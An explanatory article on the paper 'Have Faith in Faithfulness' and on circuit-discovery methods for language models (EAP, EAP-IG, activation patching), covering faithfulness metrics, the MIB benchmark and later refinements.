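# "Have Faith in Faithfulness": Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov on finding faithful circuits in language models

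## Circuits, and two ways of judging them

*Have Faith in Faithfulness*, by Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov, is about how to find the parts of a language model that carry out a particular task. This is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2024 and at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) later that year. Hanna wrote it as a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam, with Pezzelle and Belinkov as his supervisors.

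A circuit is the set of a model's parts that carry out a task, together with the connections between them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov claim that edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) finds better circuits than the fast technique it modifies, with little extra computation. They also argue that researchers should judge a new circuit by whether it reproduces the model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. Researchers had often relied instead on how closely the circuit resembled one already found.

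### The model as a graph

A language model takes in a text and outputs a score, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and later components take their input from it.

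Because the input to a component is a sum, one can split it into the contributions of earlier components. This gives a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into a later node. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Its graph therefore has 156 component nodes, plus one node for the input and one for the output logits.

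There are far more edges than nodes. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from its input. The query and key determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies from them. Each of the three has its own edge from every earlier node, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) explains. This gives GPT-2 small 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for the total of 32,491 that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use. Each of these edges covers all positions in the text. With a separate copy of every node at every position, the same model has around 590,000 edges on one set of short prompts, and Meta's Llama-3-8B has nearly 26 million.

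Researchers define a task on this graph by writing pairs of prompts and choosing a metric. In indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so the sentence no longer favours Mary over John. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In subject-verb agreement (SVA), the clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet". The metric compares verb forms that agree with the clean subject ("are") with forms that do not ("is").

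Much of what a model computes on an IOI sentence, such as that the text is English or that a name should come next, has nothing to do with which name is right. The two prompts in a pair are nearly identical so that these computations run the same way on both and cancel out. In *Attribution Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out that comparing two IOI prompts therefore cannot reveal how the model determines that it should produce a name at all.

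On a conference poster for the paper, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov define a circuit for a task as the minimal subgraph that preserves the model's behaviour when all other edges carry corrupted signals. Minimality is only a goal, since nobody can check every subset of 32,491 edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit more cautiously as a sparse subset of components or connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance under a specified intervention and evaluation method.

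### Patching, and the circuits people found with it

Activation patching is the basic experiment for deciding what belongs in a circuit. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores all the internal signals. The researcher then runs it on the clean prompt, but replaces one signal, such as the output of one head or the signal along one edge, with its stored corrupted version. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, that signal carried information the task depends on.

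If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may have made up for the loss. One can also patch in the opposite direction, restoring a single clean signal during a corrupted run, and the two directions can give different results. In Nanda's example, either of two components is enough for the model to do the task, so corrupting one has no effect, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back.

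Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the IOI behaviour of GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads in seven classes, using patching along chosen paths through the graph and a lot of inspection by hand. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. They also found heads that lower the model's preference for the right answer, and backup heads that take over from disabled name movers. When they held everything outside the circuit at average values, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

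The other circuit that recurs in this literature performs a task called Greater-Than. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that a few attention heads pass the start year to the MLPs of the last four layers, which raise the probability of later years. Their corrupted prompts have a start year ending in "01". When only the circuit received the real start year, it recovered 89.5% of the model's performance. They also ran the reverse experiment, giving the circuit the corrupted year and the rest of the model the real one, and the model favoured the wrong years.

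Work like this takes months, and automating it takes a lot of computation because each patch requires its own forward pass, one full run of the model on each prompt. Testing all 32,491 edges on a thousand prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output, works backwards, and permanently removes each edge whose corruption changes the model's output by less than a threshold. On Greater-Than it kept 68 edges, all of which the earlier manual work had identified. But ACDC still needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, and larger models have many more edges.

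### Estimating every patch at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the result of the experiment instead of running it. Nanda had proposed this kind of estimate for internal signals in general. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to every edge to find circuits.

Take an edge from node $u$ to node $v$. On the clean prompt, $v$ receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, and one term of that sum is $z_u$, the output of $u$. Patching the edge swaps this term for $z'_u$, the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt, and leaves the other terms alone. The input to $v$ therefore shifts by exactly $z'_u - z_u$. What remains is to know how strongly the model's loss responds to a shift in that input, and the gradient gives this for small shifts. If one treats the response as a straight line (a Taylor expansion cut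 off after its first-order term), the effect of the patch is

$$L(s \mid \text{edge } u \to v \text{ patched}) - L(s) \;\approx\; (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L(s).$$

Here $s$ is the clean prompt, $L(s)$ is the loss on it, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input of $v$. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For IOI, the loss can be the negative logit difference, and a large positive score then means that corrupting the edge would hurt performance.

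One forward pass on the clean prompt gives $z_u$ for every node, and one on the corrupted prompt gives $z'_u$. A single backward pass, the standard procedure for computing gradients, gives $\nabla_v L(s)$ for every node. All the edges into $v$ share one gradient, because the input to $v$ is a sum and changing any one term affects the loss in the same way as changing the total. Scoring each edge then takes one multiplication of vectors. Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for a related task, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top $k$.

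The estimate can be inaccurate because it assumes that the metric changes linearly. Nanda found it good for small signals, such as the output of a single head, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream or the output of the first MLP. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with actual patching effects on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, and found a poor correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The estimate also fails wherever the gradient is zero. This rules out one natural metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original's, because its minimum is at the unpatched model, where its gradient is therefore zero and every edge would score zero. EAP-IG addresses these gradient problems by averaging gradients over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one.

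### Overlap with a known circuit

An estimate this rough needs checking, and researchers could check it against circuits found by hand. If a fast method finds the edges that Wang and colleagues identified through many separate experiments, it is presumably doing something right. The simplest measure of overlap is intersection over union, or the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 and 120 edges with 80 in common have an overlap of 80/140, or 0.57. The same measure works for nodes.

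Syed and colleagues used a finer version, which Conmy and colleagues had introduced. It measures how well a method classifies each of the model's edges as inside or outside the reference circuit. As $k$ grows, the method's circuit includes more of the reference edges (true positives) and also more of the others (false positives). Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives a curve, and the area under it summarises how well the method separates the two groups. A perfect ranking of the edges gives an area of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5, however small the reference circuit is (the one for IOI has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's total).

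By this test, EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks, while ACDC with the KL metric won on the third. Syed and colleagues understandably called the result surprising, since EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC performs, and their own comparison had shown the approximation to be loose. This may mean that a method can match the reference circuit without accurately estimating each edge's effect.

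Conmy and colleagues warned that the circuits they used as "ground truth" were not fully reliable, because people who find circuits by hand probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. Syed and colleagues added that comparing against manual circuits doesn't help with tasks nobody understands yet, which are the ones that call for automatic discovery. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov go further and present evidence that the overlap between two circuits can mislead even when both are available.

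### Faithfulness to the model

Measuring faithfulness means comparing the circuit with the model it came from, without using an answer key. Wang and colleagues had already made faithfulness one of three criteria for a good circuit, alongside completeness (nothing that matters is missing) and minimality (nothing superfluous is present). *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, from 2024, makes it the primary standard and defines it at the level of edges.

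To test a circuit $C$, one runs the whole model on the clean prompt but controls what travels along each edge. Every node $v$ receives

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in C} z_u \;+\; \sum_{(u,v)\notin C} z'_u,$$

that is, clean signals along the edges in the circuit and corrupted signals along all the others. The corrupted signals $z'_u$ are stored values from the corrupted run. The "clean" signals $z_u$ are whatever node $u$ outputs during the test itself, after receiving its own mixture of inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes these edges as staying responsive to the current input through the selected subgraph. The distinction matters, since information about the clean prompt can reach the output only by a route that lies inside the circuit from end to end. With all edges in $C$, the test is an ordinary clean run, and with none it is an ordinary corrupted run.

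Those two extremes fix the scale. Let $b$ be the full model's average metric on the clean prompts, $b'$ its average on the corrupted prompts (still scored against the clean answers), and $m$ the average for the circuit. The normalised faithfulness is

$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

On IOI, GPT-2 small has $b = 3.80$ and $b' = 0.03$. The corrupted baseline $b'$ is close to zero because the model gives Mary and John almost equal logits when Alice is the giver. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.05 therefore has a faithfulness of $(3.05 - 0.03)/(3.80 - 0.03) = 3.02/3.77$, or about 0.80. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out the heads that work against the right answer.

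The baseline is so close to zero that dividing 3.05 by 3.80 would have given almost the same number. The subtraction matters more for SVA, because the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite verb form. Suppose a model scored 0.6 on the clean prompts and −0.6 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference between "are" and "is" would score 0, so its faithfulness would be 0.5 even though it didn't favor the correct verb form.

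Scores of this kind are now common, though their details vary. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) computes the same fraction for each pair of prompts, averages the results, and picks the smallest circuit it finds that reaches 85%. But it patches in the other direction, inserting the circuit's clean signals into a corrupted run. *MechRL* (2026) keeps the clean run but uses KL divergence to compare the full next-token distributions of the model and the circuit, so any change in the predictions lowers the circuit's score, not just a change in the preference between two answers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) showed that the score also depends on what researchers put on the edges outside the circuit.

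Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov put faithfulness first because of how researchers use circuits. After finding a circuit, researchers study its heads and MLPs, assign them roles, and draw conclusions about how the model performs the task. Those conclusions apply to the model only insofar as the circuit behaves as the model does. An unfaithful circuit may still be small and easy to understand, and may even contain many of the heads that Wang and colleagues named, but it is not a simplified model of GPT-2.

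## How EAP-IG scores edges, and how well it works

Zero gradients rule out KL divergence as a loss for EAP, and they can also make EAP miss an important edge when the loss is an ordinary one. Suppose the signal on an edge is a single number $a$, and the task metric is $\min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. The signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so patching the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But EAP multiplies the change in the signal by the slope of the metric at the clean value, $a = 2$. That slope is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

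EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the corrupted value and the clean one. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying by the change in value, 2, gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. More steps would bring the score closer, because the slopes along the whole path add up to the total change in the metric.

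The trick comes from integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017 for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* points out that EAP has essentially the same form as an older method for that problem, with the same weakness, so the same repair should work. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, that is, the vectors that represent their tokens when they enter the model. The EAP-IG score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

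$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

The first factor is the same as in EAP, and the second is an average of $m$ gradients. With $m = 1$, the only input is the clean prompt, so the formula reduces to EAP.

For simplicity, the toy example moves the signal on the edge directly, whereas EAP-IG blends the input embeddings and lets the model compute all the signals from the blend. On an IOI prompt, the vector for the second "John" starts near "Alice" and moves to "John" over the five steps, while the vectors for the other tokens stay the same. The points in between don't correspond to any text, but the model can still process them. One forward and one backward pass per step give the gradient at every node. The drawback is that the signal on a given edge may not move in a straight line, so taking more steps won't necessarily bring the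 score closer to the edge's true patching effect.

Blending also makes KL divergence usable. Its gradient is still zero at the last step, where the input is the clean prompt, but at the other four steps the blended input changes the predictions and the gradient is informative. KL divergence is convenient because it works for any task without a list of right and wrong answers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov call this version EAP-IG-KL.

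### From scores to a circuit

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use five steps for EAP-IG. They tested 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for Greater-Than, but all the larger numbers gave results similar to one another. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* suggests that fewer may be enough here because finding a circuit may not require accurate scores, or because a clean and a corrupted prompt are much closer together than, for example, a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. Five steps make EAP-IG five times slower than EAP, but it still takes little compute. In the larger models they tried, measuring the faithfulness of the finished circuits took the longest.

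Keeping the top-scoring edges, as Syed and colleagues did, can leave edges in the circuit that have no path to the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* instead uses a greedy search that starts with only the output logits and works backwards. At each step it considers every edge that feeds into a node already in the circuit, then adds the one with the largest absolute score, along with the node that edge comes from. Every node therefore has a path to the output, though not always one from the input. Finally, it prunes any node that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and repeats until none remain. Pruning doesn't change the circuit's behavior, because a head that receives only corrupted signals behaves just as it would outside the circuit.

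Ranking edges by absolute score keeps those that hurt the right answer, such as the edges of the IOI heads that lower the model's preference for it. Ranking by signed score would drop these edges, producing a circuit that performs the task better but describes GPT-2 less accurately.

### Six tasks in GPT-2 small

The main experiment compares circuits built from EAP scores, EAP-IG scores and activation patching, which measures the effect of patching each edge. EAP and EAP-IG estimate that effect, so activation patching shows what the same procedure would achieve without estimation error. Other circuits could still be more faithful, because activation patching tests each edge on its own, and the highest-scoring edges may not work well together. The circuits have between 30 and 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 when none of the smaller ones is faithful. The target was 85% faithfulness with 1–2% of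 the model's edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges.

Three of the tasks are IOI, Greater-Than and SVA. In Gender-Bias, the prompt is a phrase such as "The nurse said that", and the metric is the model's preference for the stereotypical pronoun. The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". In Capital-Country, the model must name the country after "Tirana, the capital of", and the corrupted prompt uses another capital. In Hypernymy, the model must name a category, such as "gems" or "gemstones" after "diamonds, and other". This task is hard for GPT-2 small, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov kept only the 198 prompts on which it did reasonably well.

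EAP-IG was never worse than EAP, but its advantage varied a lot by task. On IOI the two methods performed almost the same, and both stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 while activation patching quickly passed 0.8. Activation patching had this lead when the loss was logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. On Gender-Bias both methods fell somewhat short of activation patching up to 500 edges, though both eventually exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 on Greater-Than at the small circuit sizes that matter most, and by at least 0.2 on Capital-Country at every size.

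EAP failed outright on SVA. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, and at 100 and 200 edges pruning removed everything. EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, and almost nothing on this task works without that edge. EAP-IG and activation patching both ranked it highly.

On Hypernymy, EAP-IG-KL reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP reached only half. But 2,000 edges are about 6% of the model, well over the target. Activation patching never reached full faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* cautions that the EAP-IG-KL circuit may perform so well because it leaves out important heads that work against the right answer.

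EAP-IG also did better than EAP in two larger models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, wherever the two methods visibly differed. Hypernymy was again the hardest task, but EAP's collapse on SVA did not recur. These runs used 100 examples per task, left out the smallest circuits, and had no activation patching for comparison, so they show which of the two fast methods is better but not how much room for improvement remains.

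### Why it works

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG estimates patching effects more accurately than EAP, which would be the expected reason for its better results. Its errors are not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the difference between the two methods' errors is tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores have a higher Pearson correlation with the true effects, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP's ranking of all 32,491 edges is closer to the true ranking.

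These results are compatible because Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few edges with very large effects, whereas comparing full rankings gives just as much weight to the order of the thousands of edges that hardly matter. When Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compared only the top-ranked edges, EAP-IG agreed with activation patching more than EAP did for about the first 50 edges, but generally not beyond that. Their explanation is that EAP-IG gets the critical edges right. The SVA result fits this explanation, since one missing edge ruined a circuit of several hundred.

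A simpler method weakens the case for integration. At Nanda's suggestion, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also tried averaging just two gradients, one on the clean prompt and one on the fully corrupted prompt. EAP-IG beat this method only on SVA. In the toy example, the two-gradient method happens to give the exact answer, because the slopes of 0 and 1 average to 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1. EAP-IG with two steps, which uses the clean prompt and the halfway point, did worse than the two-gradient method. Much of the benefit seems to come from taking a gradient far from the clean prompt, and the exact path seems to matter less.

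Samuel Marks and colleagues developed another version at the same time, for circuits made of finer-grained features. It interpolates the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. It performed about as well as EAP-IG in the six-task comparison, but it needs separate passes for each layer, so it gets slower as models get deeper. A third version, from the software library of Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, interpolates the outputs of all nodes at once. EAP-IG performed better than this version on every task except IOI.

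### A common benchmark

The people who invented the method also ran these comparisons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduced a shared test called the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Hanna and Belinkov are among its authors, so it isn't fully independent either. But it covers many more methods and larger models, and anyone can submit a new method to its public leaderboard.

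*MIB* splits faithfulness into two scores because researchers had been using the word for two goals. Both scores use a curve of normalised faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a method can score far above 1 by finding circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is ideal and overshooting 1 worsens the score. CMD is closer to what Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov meant by faithfulness.

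The benchmark uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Besides IOI, the tasks are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour that the prompt itself answers (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). A selection of the results on the public test sets:

| Model and task | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
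|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.49 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1, MCQA | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1, ARC Challenge | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 combinations of model and task. On CMD, where lower is better, it wins four, ties four and loses three (the last three rows of the table). The loss on MCQA with Qwen-2.5 reversed on a second, private test set of 50 questions, where EAP-IG scored 0.08 and EAP scored 0.12. *MIB* concludes that EAP-IG is the best method on average by both scores, with several others close behind.

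Actual patching again did not always do well. It had the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.30, but on the same task in Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. It was run on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain this. The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so that edge scores can be checked against the correct edges. On that model, EAP-IG separated the circuit's edges from the rest slightly less well than EAP (an area under the curve of 0.71 against 0.73), and the activation-space version of EAP-IG did best, with 0.81.

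CPR and CMD give little weight to small circuits, because both measure circuit size on a linear scale, where everything below 2% of the edges makes up only a fiftieth of the range. A method whose circuits were useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.035. The methods that tie at 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small could therefore still differ greatly at the sizes that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov were aiming for.

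### What has beaten it since

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, turned the benchmark into a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The two teams with the strongest overall results both built on EAP-IG.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged each edge's scores from EAP, EAP-IG, the activation-space version and edge pruning, which trains a mask to decide which edges to keep. They started that training from the EAP-IG scores. Over three combinations of model and task, the combined method's average CPR on the private test set was 1.83, against 1.59 for EAP-IG. The higher CPR means that their circuits favoured the right answer more strongly, not that they resembled the model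 more closely. They report a tie on CMD at 0.03, but their baseline CMD figures match the benchmark's results for the activation-space version. On MCQA with Qwen-2.5, the input version of EAP-IG has a private CMD of 0.08, against 0.04 for the combined method, which therefore did improve on it for that task.

In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper co-authored by Belinkov, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to select edges from them. They recomputed the scores on resampled data, dropped edges whose sign was unreliable, and reserved a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. They also replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which looks for the best connected set of edges as a whole. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51, but most changes in the results were small and a few were for the worse. The new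 search found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy one, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the main weakness is now the scores, which don't measure an edge's importance well enough for a better search to help.

In *IPE*, the third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored whole routes from input to output instead of single edges. This gave a CPR of 2.24 on IOI in GPT-2 small, higher than EAP-IG's, but only 0.35 in Qwen-2.5. They suspect that their search covered too few of the possible routes in Qwen-2.5, which has many more of them because it has more layers.

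Outside the competition, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, replaced the straight path between the two prompts. On an IOI edge, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifth of that path, which makes many of EAP-IG's few samples uninformative, like the three flat points in the toy example. Their method starts from the clean signal and chooses each next point by following the gradient that brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. They report gains in faithfulness of up to 17.7% over earlier gradient-based methods, on six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2. With only five samples, a flat stretch can waste most of them, though it isn't an error in itself, since the loss does not change there.

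The claimed gain over EAP-IG did not appear in the one outside attempt to use EAP-GP. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026), Elimadi tried both methods on two retrained versions of GPT-2 small. On IOI, the area under the faithfulness curve was positive for EAP-IG in both models (0.87 and 0.60) and negative for EAP-GP (−0.97 and −0.70), meaning many EAP-GP circuits did worse than the fully corrupted model. EAP-IG still scored higher with a greedy search. But EAP-GP had no public code, and Elimadi's own version used one path for the whole model instead of one per node. Elimadi doesn't rule out a bug and draws no conclusion about EAP-GP in general, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claimed improvement.

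### EAP-IG as a tool

Elimadi used EAP-IG to test whether adversarial training, which makes a model robust to small hostile changes in its input, also makes its computations simpler. Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 small that had been trained further on the same billion tokens, one of them with such changes added to its embeddings. Both still solved more than 99% of IOI prompts. Each model's circuit needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness. To reach 90%, the ordinary model needed 4,000 edges and the robust one 1,000. To reach 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000.

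*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* also uses EAP-IG to find its circuits. When a study treats circuit size as a finding about the model, as Elimadi's does, the result also depends on the method. The ordinary model's circuit has 16,000 edges, about half of the model's graph, but a better way of scoring or selecting edges might reach 95% with far fewer.

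## Why overlap is no substitute for faithfulness

Once someone has published a circuit for a task, checking a new one against it only takes a comparison of two lists. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that this check can't replace a test of what the circuit does. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers study a circuit as a stand-in for the model.
2. A circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour is no stand-in for it.
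3. A circuit can overlap heavily with a known circuit and still not reproduce the behaviour.
4. So a high overlap cannot take the place of a faithfulness test.

Premises 1 and 2 follow from how researchers use circuits, so the experiments mostly concern premise 3. The conclusion is modest because it still allows for measuring overlap. The abstract of the first version made a stronger claim, that "faithfulness, not overlap, is what should be measured" when comparing how a model solves different tasks, but the revised abstract is milder.

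### One missing edge

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov took two tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand, and looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contains at least 90% of the known circuit's nodes. On Greater-Than, this circuit has a faithfulness of 51%. On IOI, it has a faithfulness of 0%, so GPT-2 small does no better with only this circuit intact than it does on a fully corrupted prompt.

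Counting shared nodes captures little about a circuit, which partly explains the IOI result. Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of attention heads, so another circuit can contain 90% of them and still lack the MLPs or connections they depend on. The SVA results suggest that counting edges doesn't solve the problem. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit shares more nodes and edges with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's does, but EAP's circuit is unfaithful and the other two are faithful.

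EAP's circuit lacks the edge from the input embeddings to MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer. Many later components depend on MLP 0's output. In a faithfulness test without this edge, MLP 0 receives the embedding of "key" when the prompt contains "keys". Even if the circuit includes all the right edges in later layers, the information they carry from MLP 0 is about the wrong noun. Pruning can then remove MLP 0 and everything that depended on it alone, which helps explain why EAP's smaller circuits on SVA disappeared.

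Removing one essential edge from a circuit barely changes its overlap score. If a working circuit has 300 edges and a second circuit has all of them except the essential one, their overlap is 299/300, or 0.997, but the second circuit's faithfulness could still be close to 0. On SVA, GPT-2 small scores 0.16 on the clean prompts and −0.16 on the corrupted ones, so a circuit with zero faithfulness favors the wrong verb form as strongly as the full model favors the right one.

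Overlap did better at ranking the two methods, which it got about right on Greater-Than and IOI. EAP-IG recovers the hand-found Greater-Than circuit with higher precision and recall than EAP, and its circuits for that task are also more faithful. On IOI, the two methods are roughly level on both overlap and faithfulness. But overlap alone would not have revealed that an EAP circuit with 90% of the right heads did nothing. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders give a separate reason for caution, which is that the faithfulness of the reference circuits themselves depends on how one ablates the rest of the model.

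Low overlap does not prove that a circuit is bad either. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a search that penalised reusing edges and found two subgraphs of GPT-2 with an edge overlap of only 4.1% that both get every IOI prompt right.

### Comparing tasks

Researchers also use overlap to ask whether a model solves two tasks in the same way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* proposes a more direct test, cross-task faithfulness, which involves running one task's circuit on another task's prompts.

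The experiment covers nine tasks, including the six from the comparison of methods and two variants of Greater-Than. In one variant the model gives the upper end of a price range, and in the other it gives the next number in a rising sequence. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov added these variants because they needed some pairs of circuits that would work on each other's tasks, and earlier work suggested that these would. For each task they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. They computed the node and edge overlap of every pair of circuits and ran each circuit on the other's task, scoring the result relative to the faithfulness of that task's own circuit.

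Every pair of circuits had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, while edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15. Nearly all of these overlaps were larger than expected for two random sets of the same sizes. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because components that every task needs would also raise overlap above chance. The three versions of Greater-Than had node overlaps of at least 0.6 and edge overlaps around 0.4, and their circuits worked on one another's prompts. Most other circuits had almost no faithfulness outside their own task.

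The Hypernymy and Capital-Country circuits have a node overlap of 0.58, perhaps because both tasks require the model to retrieve a property of a word. The Hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit has only 0.2 on Hypernymy. Overlap gives one number per pair, so it cannot predict both results. The circuits for the price and sequence variants of Greater-Than have a node overlap of 0.64, only slightly higher, yet each performs well on the other's task.

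Even 0.61 is a modest score. GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 6.12 on the clean Capital-Country prompts and −6.72 on the corrupted ones, so the Hypernymy circuit puts the right country roughly one logit ahead at best. Its partial success may also be due more to its size than to any special link between the tasks, since it is much larger than the other circuits and is moderately faithful on SVA and Gender-Bias too.

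Overall, though, overlap predicts cross-task faithfulness well. The correlation is 0.86 for node overlap and 0.83 for edge overlap. In the paper's first version, which had eight tasks, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.86. Node overlap alone explained 75% of the variation in faithfulness in that version, and adding edge overlap barely raised that share.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov reply that circuits with almost nothing in common can be expected to fail on each other's tasks, and identical circuits to succeed. Overlap would be useful if it predicted the results for pairs in between, but it predicts little there. This seems right, since a correlation can be high just because most pairs are near one extreme and a few are near the other. But few of their pairs had a moderate overlap, so the experiment shows that overlap can mislead in this range but doesn't show how often.

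### What else affects overlap

The choice of method can affect overlap more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. For each prompt they kept the top-scoring 10% of heads and MLPs, then defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of 1,000 prompts. With EAP-IG scores, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but the circuits that EAP-IG and a method called relevance patching found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

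Many of the components that the EAP-IG circuits shared seem to be general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons instead, the circuits for different tasks shared almost nothing, and that difference rose to 29.4 points. A figure like Merullo and colleagues' 78% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the IOI circuit shares with circuits for unrelated tasks.

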